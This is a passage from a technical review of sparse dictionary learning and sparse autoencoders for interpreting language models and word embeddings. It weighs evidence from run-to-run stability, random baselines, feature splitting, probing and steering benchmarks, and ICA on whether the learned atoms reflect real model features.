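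Valentin and colleagues mainly had to make k-SVD fast enough. Ordinary matching pursuit recomputes the dot products with every atom after each step. Their version updates the previous dot products instead. This works because subtracting an atom changes each dot product by an amount that depends only on how much the subtracted atom overlaps with the other atom. They compute all the overlaps once at the start, so each step only has to find the largest number in a list and subtract one list from another. Coding a vector usually takes less than a millisecond. They also update many atoms in parallel, whereas the original algorithm updates them one by one. According to the Stanford AI Lab, these changes reduced the time to learn a dictionary for a language model from an estimated 30 days to 8 minutes.

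Valentin and colleagues tested the method on the inner vectors of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using six measures from a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The measures include how accurately a dictionary reconstructs the vectors, how well single atoms detect known concepts, and how easily a language model can describe the atoms. k-SVD was competitive with autoencoders on all six. Results were similar on two versions of the image model DINOv2. Since the two methods search in completely different ways, the researchers conclude that autoencoders find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem.

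The result partly removes the objection about scale. The new version handles millions of vectors, similar to the number Cunningham and colleagues used but far fewer than Anthropic's 8 billion.

Valentin and colleagues also use older theory to estimate what any method can recover. If μ is the largest dot product, in absolute value, between two different atoms of length one, then methods such as L1 minimisation are certain to find the correct code when the number of active atoms k satisfies

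k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

In a heavily overcomplete dictionary for d dimensions, μ can't be much below 1/√d. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so μ is at least about 1/48, and the guarantee covers at most 24 active atoms. Recovery may often succeed with more, because the guarantee has to hold for even the worst combination of atoms. Real dictionaries have a higher μ than this minimum. By default, k-SVD produced many nearly parallel atoms, and the researchers had to modify it to reduce the overlap.

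The amount of data also limits the size of the dictionary. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of vectors needed grows at least with the square of the number of atoms, so a dictionary ten times as large may need a hundred times as much data.

A newer benchmark gives some support to the preference for a weak encoder. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data with known features, as the Conjecture team did in 2022, but its data is designed to reproduce problems seen in autoencoders for language models. One tested autoencoder, which uses matching pursuit instead of a single-pass encoder, reconstructed the data better without learning the true features. Its extra flexibility let it fit the interference between features, which suggests that more powerful encoders can easily overfit.

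This is closer to the overfitting that Bricken and colleagues had seen when they tried classic methods than to their fear that a strong solver would find real features that the model can't use. The finding also doesn't contradict the good results for k-SVD on Gemma, because a dictionary might do well on that benchmark and still have the wrong atoms. Gemma's true features are unknown, so the benchmark could only measure signs of a good dictionary, such as accurate reconstruction and atoms that are easy to describe.

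## Does a sparse dictionary find structure or impose it?

Sparse coding returns sparse codes for any data, because it allows no others. Suppose some vectors are spread evenly over a disc, with no special directions, and a program has to describe each of them with one atom and a positive coefficient. With six atoms, it will cut the disc into six slices, like a pie. If neighbouring vectors have related meanings, people can probably name every slice. But turning all six atoms by ten degrees would fit the data equally well and give six different slices that people could also name, so the slices come from the method rather than the data.

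Word embeddings and language models place related things close together, which is why readers found patterns in most random directions in BERT. We should therefore expect some readable atoms even if a model's vectors are not built from them. For better evidence than readability, researchers have trained dictionaries repeatedly, fitted them to random networks, varied their size and compared them with simpler tools. Most of this work concerns sparse autoencoders, but the same doubt applies to the dictionaries for word vectors.

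### Do separate runs agree?

Runs that start from different random atoms will probably divide the disc into different slices. But if the data really consist of certain atoms, separate runs should find the same ones. Arora and colleagues ran k-SVD five times on word vectors and found that about two thirds of the atoms had near-duplicates in other runs.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 32,768 units on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. To compare two runs, they paired the units one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the atoms. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

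Only 42% of the units were shared between runs. The figure was 30% for a dictionary with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched units were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Its closest available counterpart in another run responded to short fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activation space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

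How much the runs disagree depends on the type of autoencoder. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 units and a TopK rule. They counted two atoms from different runs as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a match in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of the atoms were stable, with matches in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, with matches in at most 5%.

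With an L1 penalty instead of TopK, 81% of the atoms were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but the autoencoder explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, whose dictionaries were larger and whose criterion also took the encoder into account.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable atoms mattered less. Removing stable atoms from the codes damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable atoms. They removed more of the unstable atoms because those are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable atoms mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable atoms.

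The unstable atoms occupied roughly the same region of the activation space in each run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known directions, 20 of which they had squeezed into a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but an atom for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the disc, the region is real but the individual directions depend on the run.

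More training data makes a dictionary's features more stable but does not remove the instability completely. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million activation vectors. The share of features that strictly matched rose from 2% with 5 million vectors to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so a dictionary can reconstruct vectors well long before its features stabilize. In Gerasimov's experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

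A better search may also help. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the autoencoder's single-pass encoder with FISTA, the iterative search that earlier researchers had used for word vectors. On artificial data with 768 dimensions and about 9,200 true atoms, a TopK autoencoder's atoms had an average cosine similarity of only 0.23 to the true ones. The new method recovered the atoms almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

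On real vision and language models, Choi and colleagues' method raised the agreement between runs by 17.6% for atoms and 35.9% for coefficients, compared with the average of six types of autoencoder. Some of this gain may come from the penalty they added on similar atoms that are active together, rather than from the search. Their result still suggests that some of the disagreement between runs comes from the encoder rather than the data. It also weakens Bricken and colleagues' case for the single-pass encoder.

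If separate runs find different dictionaries, they cannot all have found the true one (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). But agreement between runs does not prove that the dictionary is true, because a method with a consistent bias will make the same mistakes every time. Principal component analysis, for example, normally gives the same directions on every run, and this does not show that a model uses them.

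### Random networks and random atoms

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a good measure of learned features should give it a low score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 units from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text had activated the unit.

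The scores for trained and random models were often similar. Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models than in their largest.

In a control, every occurrence of a word received a new random vector. The descriptions then did little better than guessing, so the procedure does not find readable units in all data. A random network, by contrast, gives similar vectors to repeated occurrences of the same word, and an autoencoder can find this pattern. The pattern is real, but it comes from the text, not from anything the network has learned.

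Heap and colleagues did find that trained and random models differed in the variety of words that activated each unit. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while units in random models usually responded to only one or a few words in every layer. The description scores did not reflect this difference, because a description as simple as "responds to the word 'the'" can be accurate.

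Agreement between runs also distinguishes finding structure from imposing it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, a far smaller share of atoms was stable across runs, although the atoms' descriptions could still score well.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each atom started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to it. These autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones, explaining 79% of the variance compared with 85%, and their descriptions scored 0.88 compared with 0.90. They also did as well at editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

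This baseline is less random than it sounds, because an atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the atoms could still learn a lot during training.

Atoms held completely fixed during training are a stricter baseline, and they did clearly worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on editing facts. But they did as well as trained atoms at detecting a concept with a single unit (both scored 0.70). With more than 70,000 units to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say their results count against the usual evaluations, not against sparse autoencoders as such.

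The coordinates of a word embedding are arbitrary, so they serve as a random baseline for a sparse dictionary. People found SPINE's dimensions much easier to interpret than those coordinates. But the particular atoms may not be special, because in Templeton's work a dictionary of randomly chosen words reconstructed the embedding as well as one of selected words.

### Do atoms keep splitting?

Bricken and colleagues found that a larger dictionary sometimes replaces a unit from a smaller one with several more specific units, which researchers call feature splitting. One of their smaller dictionaries had a single unit for base64 text, and a larger one had separate units for its letters, its digits and encoded ASCII text. If a dictionary lists a model's features, a larger one should keep the features already found and add the missing ones.

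Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, studied eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units. They moved units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Adding units without a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error, so these units carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. One such unit responded to "make sure". Other units mostly duplicated existing ones, and reduced the error only when they replaced them.

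Some units in the larger dictionaries resembled a combination of several units from a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six atoms can represent every coloured shape, but it uses two atoms for each. A dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination such as "blue square", uses only one atom per input. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though the network has only six features.

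To look for atoms that combine broader features, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 atoms of one dictionary. It rebuilt each atom from about four of 2,304 broader parts. The parts of the "Einstein" atom included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time. The researchers concluded that no dictionary size gives the one correct list of features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task.

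The second autoencoder is weaker evidence than the transfer of units because it is itself a sparse dictionary. It would have returned a few parts for each atom even if the atoms were not combinations, and its reconstructions explained only 55% of the variation among the atoms.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits concepts that form a hierarchy. If so, the fact that the base64 unit splits is not evidence that the model lacks a general concept of base64, and dictionary learning is a poor way to find out whether a model has such hierarchies.

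In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most direct defence of a fixed set of features. They assume that every vector is a weighted sum of at most K atoms from a fixed set, and that the weights vary freely. They prove that, under some further conditions, no other dictionary can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than K atoms each. A dictionary with fewer atoms in total would need at least 2K atoms for some vectors.

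The assumption about strengths rules out a "blue square" atom. A single atom can replace "blue" and "square" only if the two always occur in the same proportion. If one input is strongly blue and weakly square, and another is the reverse, one atom cannot reproduce both. Whether larger dictionaries should learn combinations therefore depends on how much the strengths of real features vary.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary too small for all the atoms should find the most common ones if its sparsity is suitable. Those atoms should remain as the dictionary grows. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger dictionary.

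Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal component analysis usually produced no shared features. In hierarchies of places, species and word beginnings, some general features disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes and returned in the largest dictionaries, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence that common features persist as dictionaries grow, but 70% of 4,000 is only about 2% of the largest dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less between runs. Both results can hold if the additional atoms are mostly rare ones. Korznikov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in artificial data where some features were much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the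 most frequent.

### Are the atoms useful?

If atoms correspond to a model's own concepts, they should make it easier to detect those concepts or to change the model's behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested detection on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. It compared probes trained on up to 128 autoencoder units from Gemma 2 9B with several kinds of probe trained on the model's ordinary activations.

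For each task, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data, once with autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. An autoencoder probe won on 14 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average score on the final test. They also didn't help when there were few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language, autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

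Probes on the atoms lost to ordinary probes, but this does not show that the atoms are artificial, because an ordinary probe can also use information in the activation vector that the autoencoder leaves out. But if the atoms closely matched the concepts that people label, a few examples should have been enough to find the right atom, and probes on the atoms did not have this advantage.

Early steering results were also discouraging. The subtitle of *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering language models, states that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark did not use the best units. When they used labelled examples to select and name the units, autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from choosing the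 wrong units. But relying on labels removes one of the main advantages of autoencoders, their ability to find features without labels.

Researchers usually describe a unit by what activates it, which may be a poor guide to what the unit does. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

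*Position* defends autoencoders more broadly, arguing that the negative results concern concepts researchers already know, whereas autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. BERT's factor for converted measurements is an example. Researchers can check such a discovery by other means, so it remains useful even if another run would have divided the space differently.

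Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders for two such uses: to find spurious correlations and to find faults in datasets. The autoencoders looked promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results. The case for discovery therefore also needs comparisons with good baselines.

### Nameable axes without extra atoms

The studies so far mostly use dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Independent component analysis (ICA) shows how much one can find in word embeddings without such dictionaries. Its original purpose was to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people talking at once, recorded by several microphones. A mixture of independent signals usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. ICA therefore rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, then looks for the rotation that makes the distribution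 of values along the axes least like a bell curve.

If the data are exactly Gaussian, no rotation is better than any other. ICA finds at most as many components as there are dimensions, and with all 300 components it reproduces a 300-dimensional word vector exactly.

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, found that most of the components represented semantic features. They measured how readable the components were by using the word intrusion test with both people and language models. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023), one axis of a skip-gram embedding has high values for "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", while "ferrari" has high values on an axis for cars and an axis for Italian things. As in sparse coding, a few components describe most of a word's meaning, but ICA doesn't limit how many components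 a word may use.

ICA often favours sparse components because it searches for distributions unlike a bell curve, such as those with many values near zero and a few large ones. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) points out that the components are also not fully independent. They may not recur across runs either, so *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (2024) groups the components from different runs into clusters before naming them.

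The small dictionaries for Pythia had already suggested that readable atoms are weak evidence of superposition, and ICA shows the same for word embeddings. But ICA's success is not evidence against superposition either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a method limited to as many components as dimensions can't give each feature its own component if there are more features than dimensions. It has to merge some features and leave out others.

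The number of recurring directions is better evidence. In Gerasimov's main experiment, about 8,500 atoms were stable, far more than the 768 dimensions of the standard small GPT-2's vectors. Some of these atoms may be combinations like "blue square", which could recur reliably even if the model had fewer than 768 features. Leask and colleagues found 2,304 broader parts, which is still more than 768, but they chose that number themselves. Superposition could plausibly explain so many stable atoms, though these experiments do not establish it.

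Recent work on neurons makes the answer less certain. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, discusses a study by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, often with minor related ones.

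According to the discussion, this figure is not directly comparable with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. If the figure is accurate, mixed neurons are much rarer in large models than the superposition hypothesis led people to expect. It is still compatible with superposition, because many neurons in the toy networks also had one main feature and responded more weakly to others.

### Which atoms pass

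The common atoms that recur from run to run are the best candidates for features of the trained model. Many of them remain as the dictionary grows, they largely disappear when the network's weights are random, and removing them harms the model's predictions. For many rarer atoms, the evidence supports only the existence of a region of activation space, which several dictionaries divide in different ways.

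The evidence does not support the claim that a dictionary gives a complete and unique list of features. A readable description of a unit is weak evidence of structure by itself, since units from random networks also have readable descriptions. For concepts that people can already label, autoencoders have shown no consistent advantage over ordinary probes.

Researchers have tested the atoms of word embeddings less thoroughly. Many reappear across runs, and people find them much easier to interpret than arbitrary axes. But these results concern patterns in how words occur together rather than how a model works.
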